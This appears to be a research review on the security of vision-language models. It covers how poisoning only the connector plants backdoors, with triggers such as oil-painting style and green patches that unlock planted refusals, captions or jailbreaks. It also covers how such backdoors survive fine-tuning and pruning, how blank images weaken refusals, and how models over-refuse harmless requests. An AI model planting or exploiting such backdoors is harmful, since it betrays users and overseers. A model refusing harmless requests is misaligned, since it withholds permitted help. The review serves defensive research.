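These results come from clean images, so they do not show how a connector responds to an attack. Suppose the features of ordinary images are pairs such as (3, 0) and (5, 0), where the second number is always zero, and the connector multiplies that number by 100. Every ordinary image keeps its neighbours and can be reconstructed perfectly. But an attack that changes the features from (3, 0) to (3, 0.1), a change of about 3 percent, changes the output from (3, 0) to (3, 10), a change of more than 300 percent. A connector that loses information is not necessarily sensitive to attacks either, because discarding detail can also discard a perturbation.

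The missing experiment would repeat these measurements on pairs of clean and attacked images. Researchers could compare classifiers on each side of the connector and also check whether an attacked image is still closer to its own clean version than to any of thousands of other clean images. If it is before the connector but not after, while a version with random noise of the same size passes on both sides, the connector has made the attack's effect relatively larger. The word lookups work only after the connector, but they could show whether the tokens for a bus now map to "boat" or to no recognizable word, and whether dead tokens have become active. Reconstruction is less suitable, since a network trained on clean images may fail on attacked ones simply because they are unfamiliar.

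Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, carried out part of this programme. They altered 200 photographs, with a budget of 16/255, to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe a coconut. The first stage of the attack targeted the visual encoder and used no text prompt. For 38 images, this stage reached a low error and the word "coconut" later appeared in the model's description. The researchers classed another 153 images as resistant because this stage did not reach a low error. They then used the logit lens to compare the rank of "coconut" among the model's 152,064 vocabulary entries for the altered and clean images.

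| Images | At the connector's output | At the language model's last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded (38) | 5,724 places higher | 3,754 places higher |
| Resistant (sample of 50) | 3,619 places higher | 1,580 places lower |

For resistant images, the change reversed around layers 15 to 18 of the language model's 28 layers. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the attack corrupts all images by a similar amount before they reach the language model, which then amplifies the corruption in some and suppresses it in others.

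Their results only partly support this. The shift at the connector's output was more than one and a half times as large for the successful attacks as for the unsuccessful ones, so the two groups already differed there. A simple classifier could also separate the groups fairly well from the connector's output, although the researchers warn that they had defined the groups using a loss computed from the same vectors. In the successful attacks, the shift shrank inside the language model, which is hard to call amplification. The logit lens they used is also least reliable at the connector's output.

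Another result casts doubt on the measurements. Arokiaraj and colleagues report that after the word "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th for all 200 images, clean and attacked. A model that uses the picture at all should give different ranks for different pictures. They also report that the attack brought the average error over the three-token target, "A coconut.", close to zero, which is impossible if both figures come from the same prompt. A token in 3,488th place has a probability of at most 1/3,488, so its error is at least 8.2 and the average over the three tokens is at least 2.7. The fixed rank probably reflects a fault in the measurement, not the "architectural constant" they infer.

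Even without these problems, the experiment couldn't separate the connector from the encoder, because it compares ranks only from the connector's output onward. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more suitable design. The researchers compute a separate attack against each layer of the vision and language networks, by minimising the cosine similarity between that layer's clean and attacked features, and trace each attack's effect through all the other layers. Recording the vectors immediately before and after the connector in such an experiment, with random noise as a control, would show how much of the disturbance is already present in the image features when they reach the connector.

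## Testing whether a poisoned connector can corrupt the model

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a multimodal model by changing only its connector. *ProjLens* demonstrated this in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and other researchers have done the same in Qwen3-VL, a newer model with a more complicated connector. The connector is therefore a security risk, but other parts can hold a backdoor too. When researchers planted the same backdoor in each part of a speech model separately, the encoder held it better than the connector did.

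### Four planted behaviours

ProjLens froze LLaVA's encoder and language model and fine-tuned the connector on data with about one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. It planted four behaviours, each with its own trigger and dataset. It checked general ability with POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. The original model scored 80.2.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Success on triggered images | POPE afterwards |
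|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer | Faint noise over the whole image | 91.8% | 80.9 |
| Adding a fixed sentence to the caption | Small green patch in a fixed place | 98.3% | 79.2 |
| Describing a different picture | Prohibition sign in a random place | 97.0% | 82.2 |
| Complying with harmful requests (jailbreak) | Oil-painting style | 82.0% | 62.5 |

None of the planted outputs appeared before fine-tuning. The connector also learned its ordinary task from the clean examples. In the refusal experiment, for instance, accuracy on clean VQA v2 images rose from 57.9 to 66.7 percent.

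The jailbreak version lost much more general ability than the other three. Its POPE score fell by 17.7 points, and its score on MathVista, a test of mathematical questions about images, fell from 24.3 to 17.7. The others lost at most 2.4 points on either test.

This damage to the model's answers to ordinary questions may have come from so much training on refusals rather than from the backdoor itself. When there was no trigger, LLaVA gave harmless answers to only 25 percent of the harmful requests in the dataset before fine-tuning, and to 99.2 percent afterwards. Fine-tuning the connector had trained the model to refuse, as well as to make an exception for oil paintings. A connector trained on the same clean examples without the poisoned ones would show whether the backdoor was responsible, but ProjLens has no such control. Its absence also weakens several of the paper's other findings.

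Poisoning also affected clean images. The planted refusal almost never appeared without the trigger, but its measured probability rose from 13.3 to 50.9 percent. This figure is an average over the $T$ tokens of the planted sentence $y$:

$$P_{\mathrm{bkd}}=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,q,y_{<t})\right)^{1/T}$$

An average of 50.9 percent per token gives a 20-token sentence a probability of about one in 700,000, so it doesn't mean that the model is about to refuse half of all questions. The formula also calculates each token's probability as if the model had already written the earlier ones. The average can therefore rise because the model has memorised how the sentence continues, even if it is no more likely to begin it. ProjLens treats the increase as a hidden bias towards the planted output, but the probability of the first few tokens alone would be better evidence of such a bias.

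### Searching the connector for the trigger

The researchers first trained a small classifier, or probe, to tell triggered images from clean ones using the average of the poisoned connector's visual tokens. They also included two attempts to plant a refusal, which had failed because the trigger was too small or too faint.

| Behaviour and trigger | Attack success | Probe's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, oil-painting style | 82.0% | 98.2 |
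| Refusal, noise over the whole image | 91.8% | 85.7 |
| Added sentence, green patch | 98.3% | 82.1 |
| False description, prohibition sign | 97.0% | 71.0 |
| Refusal, noise in a small area | 7.7% | 56.1 |
| Refusal, very small green patch | 1.5% | 19.4 |

ProjLens concludes that a backdoor needs trigger features that are separable in the connector's output. The failed attempts do have the lowest F1 scores for a probe that detects triggered images from that output. Among the four successful attacks, however, the least successful was the easiest to detect. The prohibition sign trigger worked 97 percent of the time, yet the probe's F1 was only 71.0, close to the 66.7 it would have scored by labelling every image as triggered.

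The failed attempts may also have scored low because their triggers changed the picture so little. The very small patch was 7 pixels wide, and averaging 576 tokens dilutes any trace it left. A classifier would probably recognise an oil painting from the encoder's features alone. Running the probe on those features, and on the output of the original connector, would show how much of the separation came from poisoning.

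Next, the researchers looked at how fine-tuning had changed the connector's two weight matrices. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple components:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T}$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the poisoned matrix minus the original one. Each component responds to one input direction, $v_i$, and adds to the output in one direction, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. If the backdoor were a single strong addition to the weights, one component should account for most of the change. In the second matrix, the largest component accounted for about 20 percent of the change's variance in three versions and less than 50 percent in the jailbreak version.

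ProjLens's description of this change as diffuse is only partly right. If the change were spread evenly across the matrix's 4,096 components, each would account for about 0.02 percent of it, so a component that accounts for 20 percent is far above an even share.

The backdoor itself fits into very few components. When the researchers took the original connector and added only the largest component of each matrix's change, the trigger never produced a refusal. When they added the three largest, it produced one in 75.4 percent of cases, and the highest rate they reached this way was 89.1 percent. They ran this test only for the refusal.

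Finally, the researchers looked for trigger neurons, hidden units between the connector's two layers that respond only when the trigger is present. For the refusal backdoor, they measured how strongly and how often each of the 4,096 units was active on clean and triggered images. The distributions for the two sets of images were almost identical, so the researchers concluded that there are no dedicated trigger neurons.

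Similar overall activation distributions for clean and triggered inputs can't rule out trigger neurons. Suppose one unit is active for 10 percent of clean inputs and 90 percent of triggered ones, while another does the opposite. The overall distribution stays the same, although both units respond strongly to the trigger. A handful of trigger neurons among thousands would also be hard to see in a plot of the distribution. Comparing each unit's activity on clean inputs with its activity on triggered ones would be a better test.

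### How the visual tokens move

To explain how the backdoor works, the researchers passed each image through the original and poisoned connectors and calculated the difference between the two sets of visual tokens. They then decomposed this difference in the same way as the weights. This time one component stood out, so the tokens had shifted largely in a shared direction. That direction was almost the same for every image, with or without the trigger. The similarity between images was over 99 percent for three behaviours and 91 to 95 percent for the refusal.

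The distance each token moved did vary, and it closely followed the length, or norm, of the encoder's feature vector for that patch, with a correlation above 0.95. Put together, the proposed mechanism is roughly:

$$h'_j \approx h_j + c\,\|z_j\|\,v$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature vector for patch $j$, $h_j$ is the original visual token, $h'_j$ is the poisoned one, $v$ is the shared direction and $c$ is a constant. For the refusal backdoor, the researchers decoded $v$ into words with the logit lens. The results often included "I", "m" and "given", which all occur in the planted refusal.

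According to ProjLens, the trigger changes the norms of some feature vectors, which moves their tokens further towards the planted output. If the tokens move far enough, the language model produces that output. Tokens from clean images move in the same direction, but not far enough to produce it, which would explain the raised probability of a refusal.

The decoded words link the shared direction to the refusal, but the correlation is weak evidence because almost any change to the weights would produce it. For a single matrix,

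$$\Delta W z_j=\|z_j\|\;\Delta W\frac{z_j}{\|z_j\|}$$

Doubling the length of a feature vector doubles its shift, whether $\Delta W$ came from poisoned or clean training. This is only approximately true of a two-layer connector, but vector length and shift size should still correlate strongly. Clean fine-tuning might also move all tokens in a shared direction, for example one that favours short answers. Because ProjLens compares the poisoned connector with the connector before fine-tuning, it can't separate the effects of the backdoor from those of ordinary learning.

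The researchers also didn't test whether the change in norm activates the backdoor. To do so, they could rescale a triggered image's feature vectors to the norms they have without the trigger, while keeping their directions. If the planted output still appears, the change in norm isn't the cause.

Even when poisoning alters only the connector's weights, the backdoor can work through the language model's attention. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA's connector on poisoned data and then examined attention inside the language model. In its middle layers, image tokens normally receive much less attention than the words of the prompt. With a trigger present, image tokens received more attention than the prompt, and the extra attention went to the tokens covering the trigger. When the researchers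 made the model spread its attention evenly over the image tokens, the backdoor stopped working, even though the trigger was still in the picture.

### Removing the backdoor

If the backdoor occupies only a few components of the weight change, subtracting those components should remove it. ProjLens tested this by removing between one and five of the largest components from one matrix at a time. The table gives the best result for each matrix. The repair scores appear to come from triggered images, so the last column adds the poisoned model's score on clean images for comparison. Caption scores are multiplied by 100 to match the usual scale, so ProjLens's 0.42 becomes 42.

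| Behaviour | Measure | Before repair | First matrix repaired | Second matrix repaired | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Accuracy | 6.0 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 |
| Jailbreak | Harmless answers | 28.9 | 86.9 | 53.3 | 99.2 |
| Added sentence | Caption score | 37 | 42 | 33 | 92 |
| False description | Caption score | 18 | 26 | 42 | 95 |

For two behaviours, removing a single component produced most of the improvement. It raised accuracy from 6.01 to 65.57 percent in the refusal version (second matrix) and the share of harmless answers from 28.91 to 86.91 percent in the jailbreak version (first matrix). The repair worked poorly for the two captioning behaviours, where the best scores were less than half the same models' scores on clean images. It is also unclear from the caption scores whether the planted text was gone.

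Later tests of the method also gave mixed results. In *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied it to six standard backdoors in a captioning model and measured their success rates with some visual tokens dropped. Three rates fell to 1.3 percent or less, two fell to 17 and 29 percent, and one stayed at 90 percent.

One likely reason for the failures is that the largest components of the weight change also contain what the connector learned from clean data. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* addresses this by approximating an unpoisoned model from a small set of clean examples. Comparing this approximation with the poisoned model identifies the backdoor's directions, and a single projection removes them. Attack success fell to near zero in every setting tested, which supports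 the idea that a backdoor occupies a few directions, though not always the largest ones.

In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted six kinds of backdoor in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B by training only the connector. The attacks succeeded between 91 and almost 100 percent of the time, which extends the ProjLens result to Qwen3-VL's four-module connector. The researchers then repaired the connector by restoring some of its original weights.

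Unlike ProjLens, their study includes a connector fine-tuned on clean data as a control. They searched for the small changes to each connector's weights that most increased the model's error on clean images. The error rose more with each of the three poisoned LLaVA connectors they tested than with the clean one. Because the test changed weights rather than images, it doesn't show that poisoned connectors are more sensitive to adversarial images.

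Their repair finds the outputs of each connector layer that are most sensitive to such changes and resets the weights that produce them to their original values. It cut the attack success rate to 1.7 percent or less in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. Performance on clean images mostly held up, although accuracy fell from 41.6 to 26.6 percent in one LLaVA test.

Restoring the same number of randomly chosen outputs also weakened most of the backdoors, leaving average attack success rates of 12 percent for LLaVA and 25 percent for Qwen3-VL. In captioning tests on Qwen3-VL, attacks still succeeded at least 83 percent of the time when only the first layer of each module was repaired, and 31 to 67 percent of the time when only the second was. These backdoors seem to depend on many weights working together across both layers. That fits ProjLens's failure to find trigger neurons better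 than it fits its success in removing some backdoors through one matrix.

### Planting the same backdoor elsewhere

All these experiments show that poisoning the connector is enough to create a backdoor, but not that it is necessary or that the connector is easier to poison than other parts. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) compares the connector with the other parts of a speech model, which has an audio encoder, a connector made of three convolutional layers, and a small language model. The trigger, the sound of a typewriter, made the speech model transcribe any recording as a fixed sentence in one experiment and label any speaker as angry in the other.

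| Part trained on poisoned data | Fixed transcription | "Angry" label |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Encoder only | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector only | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model only | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Encoder and language model | 98.7% | 96.3% |

The encoder was the most effective single place to plant either backdoor. Both attacks worked almost perfectly when the connector stayed clean and frozen (last row), so poisoning the connector wasn't necessary. The comparison favours the encoder, though, because the researchers trained 15 of its 24 layers but adapted the language model only through LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the model's weights frozen and trains small additional matrices. A fairer test would give each part the same number of trainable weights.

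The encoder can hold a backdoor in vision models too. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) describes a backdoor that other models inherit when developers build them on the poisoned encoder, with no further backdoor training. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that includes all four of ProjLens's behaviours, trains the connector and language model together, so its results don't show how much each contributes to the backdoor.

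Fortier and colleagues also froze parts of the fully poisoned speech model and trained the rest of a new model around them on clean data. The transcription backdoor disappeared in every case. The "angry" label appeared in 19.1 percent of triggered cases with a poisoned connector, close to the 16.7 percent expected from guessing randomly among the dataset's six emotions, but in 63.5 percent with a poisoned encoder. Training the other parts on clean data can therefore neutralise a poisoned connector, but people who download a finished connector may not do any further training.

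### Shared connectors

Connectors are easy to share because they are small and can be trained without changing the rest of the model. Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026), in *Projector Is All You Train*, found that training only the connector was enough to adapt language models to 3D input. This was about twice as fast as also training the language model, and it left the model's existing abilities intact. The developers of LLaVA have released connector weights separately, and users of PandaGPT, a model that accepts several kinds of input, combine its connector with an encoder and a language model obtained from their official sources.

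This arrangement gives attackers a practical reason to target the connector. Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out that anyone can detect tampering with a public encoder or language model by comparing the file with the official release. A connector that a third party has trained for a new task has no official version to compare it with. Many backdoor studies therefore assume that the attacker can change only the connector or a similar add-on, which helps explain why so much of the evidence concerns the connector.

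In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied this supply-chain risk in PandaGPT and two similar models. In PandaGPT, the poisoned connectors' weights had a cosine similarity of more than 0.97 with those of clean connectors, and the model never produced the planted phrase in response to ordinary inputs. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on clean data, a connector poisoned through images still had an attack success rate of 81 percent for images and about 99 percent for audio and text. Pruning 30 percent of the connector left success rates of at least 96 percent. Pruning 40 percent cut them to between 4 and 25 percent, but also lowered caption quality by about a tenth.

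These attacks also need a perturbation computed for each input, and the perturbations were effective even with a clean connector. They produced the planted phrase in 81.5 percent of image tests, 98.5 percent of audio tests and 99.2 percent of text tests, although the text attack altered internal vectors instead of actual words. Poisoning the connector raised the image figure to 99.5 percent and made little difference to the others.

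Researchers have begun developing checks that don't require knowledge of the trigger. *EntropyScan* (2026) measures how the language model's early layers distribute attention over an image and compares this with benign fine-tuned models. Its authors believe it is the first method for checking a whole vision-language model. *HalluProbe* (2026) instead uses the fact that poisoned models tend to hallucinate one particular word connected with the planted output.

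LoRA adapters for language models raise a similar problem and have been studied more. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public sites host hundreds of thousands of these adapters, and users often install them after only a quick check. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no institution reviews them and that their weights are hard to inspect for hidden behaviour.

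*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) classifies an adapter as safe or poisoned from its weights alone, without running it. *LoRAScan* (2026) works while the model is running and rejects inputs that cause unusually concentrated activity in an adapter's narrow middle layer. An MLP connector like LLaVA's has no such narrow layer, so this method would need changes to work there.

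Repair is also harder for a connector from an unknown source. Liu and colleagues' method needs the original weights, which a user won't have if the supplier trained the connector from scratch.

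## Testing whether text safety training holds for images

A model that refuses harmful text may still comply when it receives the same content as an image. In 2024, two research groups attributed this to the representation gap, which would make the connector a possible cause. Later experiments only partly support that explanation. Some recent models refuse harmful images almost as often as harmful text, and many of the remaining failures happen after the model has recognised what the image shows.

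### One harmful input in two forms

A paired test gives a model the same harmful content as text and as an image to measure how well its safety training transfers. Researchers can also give the text to the language model as it was before any training on images, to check whether that training has weakened refusals in general.

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran the first detailed test of this kind in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*. They collected 20,531 images, of which 10,631 showed alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives or insulting gestures and 9,900 showed blood or pornography. A LLaVA-1.6 model captioned each image, and the caption served as the text version. The researchers told each tested model to describe the toxic content of the input, and a language model judged whether the reply was toxic. The table gives the percentage of inputs that received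 a non-toxic reply. Xu and colleagues treat these replies as refusals.

| Model | Content | Original language model, text | Combined model, text | Combined model, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | Guns | 52.46 | 51.94 | 1.95 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | Alcohol | 32.52 | 32.03 | 0.25 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | Blood | 12.31 | 11.72 | 0.56 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | Guns | 39.45 | 39.27 | 0.75 |
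| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | Alcohol | 21.60 | 21.05 | 0.00 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | Blood | 8.46 | 7.11 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Guns | 86.42 | 86.90 | 5.72 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Alcohol | 85.05 | 83.25 | 5.48 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Blood | 35.60 | 33.86 | 1.46 |

Visual training hardly changed how often the models refused text, and the largest fall in any category was less than three percentage points. This is unsurprising for InstructBLIP, because its developers kept the language model frozen. None of these models refused more than 6 percent of the images in any category, whether they used LLaVA's MLP connector or InstructBLIP's Q-Former. More thorough safety training on text helped only a little. When Xu and colleagues built a LLaVA-style model on a language model with such training, it refused between 3 and 11 percent of the images.

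*Text2VLM* (2025) converted harmful text prompts into a mixture of image and text, and LLaVA and VILA models refused the converted prompts less often than the originals. The difference was clearest for medical requests. On other datasets the models had refused few of the original prompts, so their refusal rates could not fall much.

### Tracing the refusal through the layers

Xu and colleagues then looked for the layers in which a refusal begins. They applied the logit lens at each layer $j$ to get a probability $P_j(x)$ for every possible next word $x$, and measured how much it had grown since the layer before:

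$$D_j(x)=\log\frac{P_j(x)}{P_{j-1}(x)}$$

The researchers recorded the first layer at which the probability of an apology word such as "sorry" grew by a larger factor than that of any other word. For example, if "sorry" rises from 0.1 to 2 percent, the layer counts if no other word has grown twentyfold or more. To get a clear signal, the researchers had told the models to apologise whenever the input was toxic. The method may therefore locate layers that carry out this instruction as well as those that learned to refuse in safety training.

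GPT-4o marked the harmful words in each caption. The model's attention to these words peaked in the same layers where apology words rose. The researchers blocked this attention in five layers at a time, and refusals of text fell most when they blocked the layers they had identified. This is good evidence that those layers use the harmful words to produce a refusal.

The evidence about images is weaker. At each layer, Xu and colleagues averaged the token vectors of an image and of its caption, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two averages. In the refusal layers, it was well below CLIP's similarity for the same pairs. They conclude that the image vectors are too far from the matching text for these layers to detect the harm. But CLIP is trained directly to produce high similarity for matching pairs, and cosine values from two different networks have no common scale. A better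 reference would be the similarity between each image and the caption of a different image.

In a final experiment, they added the average caption vector to every image token:

$$h'_k=h_k+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}t_i$$

Here $h_k$ is the vector of image token $k$, and $t_1$ to $t_m$ are the vectors of the caption's tokens at the same layer. The model refused more images when the researchers made this change, most of all in the refusal layers. They present this as evidence that closing the gap restores safety. But the added vector comes from the harmful caption, so the model may have refused for the same reason it refuses the caption, without the image tokens becoming any easier to interpret.

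A vector from a harmless caption and a random vector of the same size would both help as controls. Any large enough disturbance might increase refusals, so *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) uses the random control to compare five ways of steering models back towards refusal.

Xu and colleagues' account is still plausible. The connector's output could be clear enough for the language model to describe a picture but too unlike text to trigger a refusal. The LatentLens work is compatible with this, because a token can lie near the right words but outside the region that refusal training affected. But the measurements come from inside the language model, so they can't show whether the distance from text arises in the encoder, the connector or the language model's layers.

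### Refusing to describe a glass of beer

One of Xu and colleagues' example images shows a young man drinking a beer. The three models described a relaxed scene in a bar, and the researchers counted each description as a failure. They had also trained a version of LLaVA to bring image and text vectors closer together, and they counted its refusal to describe the picture as a success. Two other examples show a revolver on a table and a hand holding a lit cigarette. Most users would want a description of all three, so some of the near-zero scores for images reflect sensible behaviour. It is stranger that Qwen-VL-Chat refused 83 percent of the captions about alcohol.

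The two versions also present the harm differently. A caption states it in a word or two, while in a photograph the gun may occupy only a few patches out of hundreds. A machine-written caption can also leave out the harmful object or overemphasize it. In one of the researchers' tests, an image classifier they trained to detect toxic pictures blocked only 40 percent of them, which suggests that many are hard to tell from ordinary photographs.

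LLaVA and InstructBLIP refused so little text in some categories that their refusal rates could not fall much for images, so Qwen-VL-Chat is the most informative of the three models. Even if it was wrong to refuse the captions, it treated the text and image versions of the same content very differently. The test is therefore stronger evidence of inconsistency between text and images than of dangerous behaviour.

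It also shows that lost information was not the main problem. The models described the beer, the cigarette and the revolver accurately, and a LLaVA-1.6 model had written all the captions from the images.

### Unnoticed, unrefused or only harmful together

A model can answer unsafely because it does not recognise a harmful object, because it recognises the object but does not refuse, or because the image and text are harmful only when combined. A connector that loses information would explain only the first kind of failure.

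Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, inspected 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. Each request had harmless-looking text that the image made unsafe, a problem they call cross-modal safety drift. In 37 percent of cases, the answer took no account of the danger in the image. For example, one user asked how to get a message across in a high-pressure situation and attached a picture of a woman holding a gun. The model gave ordinary advice on speaking clearly. In the other 63 percent, the model responded to the dangerous content without treating it as a safety problem. For instance, it identified a firearm and then offered general principles for swapping its parts.

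The 37 percent figure probably overstates how often recognition failed, since a model can detect a gun without mentioning it. Veikherman and colleagues found that models often don't use evidence present in the visual tokens.

In a pilot test by Xiao and colleagues, the model responded safely to 98.3 percent of requests when the harmful cue was in the text but only 53.3 percent when it was in the image. The researchers then compared pairs of prompts with the same unsafe image and underlying intention, where only one prompt in each pair stated the harm in words. Inside the model, the two prompts had similar positions on an axis for meaning, but the explicit one was much further towards refusal. Both prompts included the image, so the presence of visual tokens alone did not prevent the move towards refusal.

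Xiao and colleagues also report that harmful words received 16.2 percent of the attention paid to text, while visual tokens showing something harmful received 3.0 percent of the attention paid to the image. These shares can't be compared without knowing what fraction of the tokens in each input were harmful. If attention were spread evenly, one harmful word among ten would get 10 percent, and five harmful visual tokens among 500 would get 1 percent.

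Some requests are harmful only when image and text are read together. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark of such requests with 167 cases written by people and 102 written with the help of AI. In one case, the image shows the ground from a rooftop, and the user asks for encouragement to explore new worlds. Together, they suggest that the user is thinking of jumping. Human judges rated 15 models on the cases written by people. The best, GPT-4V, responded safely 53.3 percent of the time, and 13 of the 15 scored below 50 percent.

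The benchmark's creators identify three abilities that a safe answer may need: integrating the image with the text, knowing the relevant laws, customs or dangers, and working out what the user may intend. LLaVA's connector can't do the integration, because it converts the picture without access to the question. The language model has to infer the danger, and it could fail even if the visual tokens exactly matched the vectors of a perfect caption. Models released since 2024 still have this problem. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B gave unsafe answers to 46.7 percent of the SIUO cases they used and Gemma-3-12B to 68.9 percent.

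### What a blank image changes

Even a blank image can affect whether a model refuses a request. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) used VLSafe, which pairs each of 1,110 harmful typed requests with a harmless picture that the model doesn't need in order to answer. The table gives the rates of unsafe responses.

| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
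|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Request and a caption of the picture | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Request and the picture | 61.5% | 31.8% |
| Request and a blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% |
| Request and a picture with heavy noise | 57.2% | 32.9% |

The harmful content was in the typed text, so the models could not have missed it. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to the representation gap. They plotted the final input token's vector along the two directions in which these vectors varied most, and the inputs with images formed a separate group. They argue that images push the model out of the region where it learned to refuse. The plot is consistent with this but can't establish the cause, since the inputs with images were also hundreds of tokens longer. The effect was smaller on a second dataset, which contained jailbreak prompts. There, a blank image raised the 7B model's unsafe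 rate from 12.7 to 23.9 percent.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, repeated the experiment with 17 open models. Some of these have a reasoning mode that can be on or off, which made 22 settings in total. Besides 655 harmful requests, the researchers used 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. With both kinds, they could distinguish a general change in willingness to refuse from a change in the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones:

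$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H)+z(F)\big),\qquad d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and $F$ is the share of harmless ones. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The refusal threshold $c$ is higher when the model refuses less overall, and $d'$ is higher when its refusals better separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

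One of the models was a LLaVA-1.5-7B called Clean. With a blank image, its refusal rate fell from 61.8 to 29.3 percent for harmful requests and from 20.9 to 4.8 percent for harmless ones. The model could still tell the two kinds of request apart about as well as before ($d'$ stayed at about 1.1), but its threshold for refusing rose from 0.25 to 1.10.

The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model refuse less in seven and more in ten. Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, refused 40.0 percent of the harmless requests without the image and 74.1 percent with it. These increases are evidence against the explanation that visual tokens simply lie outside the region where refusals work, because refusals should then fall in every model.

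Results from a second LLaVA-1.5-7B, called Mixed, suggest that training determines whether a blank image raises or lowers refusals. Mixed has the same design as Clean, but its training data included VLGuard, a set of examples that teach safe responses to images. A blank image raised its refusal rate from 87.2 to 95.4 percent for harmful requests and from 56.8 to 71.9 percent for harmless ones. The connector's design can't explain the opposite effects, because both models share it, although its trained weights may differ.

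Photographs had nearly the same effect as the blank image. In 11 of the 15 settings where Zhang and colleagues could compare them, neutral text with as many tokens as the image did not reproduce the shift, so longer input does not usually explain it.

They also tested how the image shifts the threshold. In most of the models, the image came after the request, so it could not affect how the model processed the request's words, but the threshold still moved. When the researchers stopped later tokens in Clean from attending to the image, refusals of harmful requests rose from 29.2 to 55.0 percent, close to the 61.1 percent without an image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they measured the average change that a blank image makes to the final input token's vector, then added that change to the same vector for 100 harmless requests that had no image. The model refused 21 more of them, whereas a random change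 of the same size led to five fewer refusals.

A shift in the model's internal vectors can therefore alter refusals, as Liu and colleagues proposed. But the shift may reflect what the language model learned to do when a picture is present, rather than a fault in the connector's translation.

Zhang and colleagues dispute the conclusion of *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that refusal depends mainly on the text and not on the image, but the two sets of results are compatible. In both studies, a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmful requests from about 97 to 98.5 percent. Li and colleagues had chosen requests that models refuse consistently, which left little room for change. Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless requests that sound risky, and a blank image raised the same model's refusals of these from 50.3 to 77.6 percent.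 The text seems to determine whether a model refuses in clear cases, but the presence of an image can change the result in borderline ones.

### Whether visual training weakens the language model

A rival explanation is that training on images damages the language model's refusals, whether harmful content arrives as text or as an image. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They applied LLaVA's training to LLaMA-2-Chat, a language model with extensive safety training, after removing every example that automatic filters flagged as unsafe. They also trained versions with added safety data, and did the same with Tulu-2, a similar language model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

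| Model | Unsafe rate, text tests | Unsafe rate, image tests | Harmless text requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat before visual training | 10.4% | – | 68.0% |
| After visual training | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| With VLGuard mixed into visual training | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| With VLGuard after visual training | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |
| Tulu-2 after visual training | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
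| With text-only safety training afterwards | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
| With image safety training afterwards | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

In Lee and colleagues' study, visual training raised LLaMA-2-Chat's average unsafe rate on text fivefold, even though the training data was filtered. Xu and colleagues found text refusals almost unchanged, but the two groups used different kinds of text. Lee and colleagues' average mostly reflects WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, where the unsafe rate rose from 10.9 to 58.1 percent. On their other text test, it rose from 6.5 to 26.2 percent. Visual training may leave a model able to refuse plain requests but make it easier to jailbreak.

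Adding a blank image to typed requests raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 1.9 percent to 56.9 percent. The model had already been through visual training, and its weights were the same in both tests, so weakened text refusals can't account for the increase.

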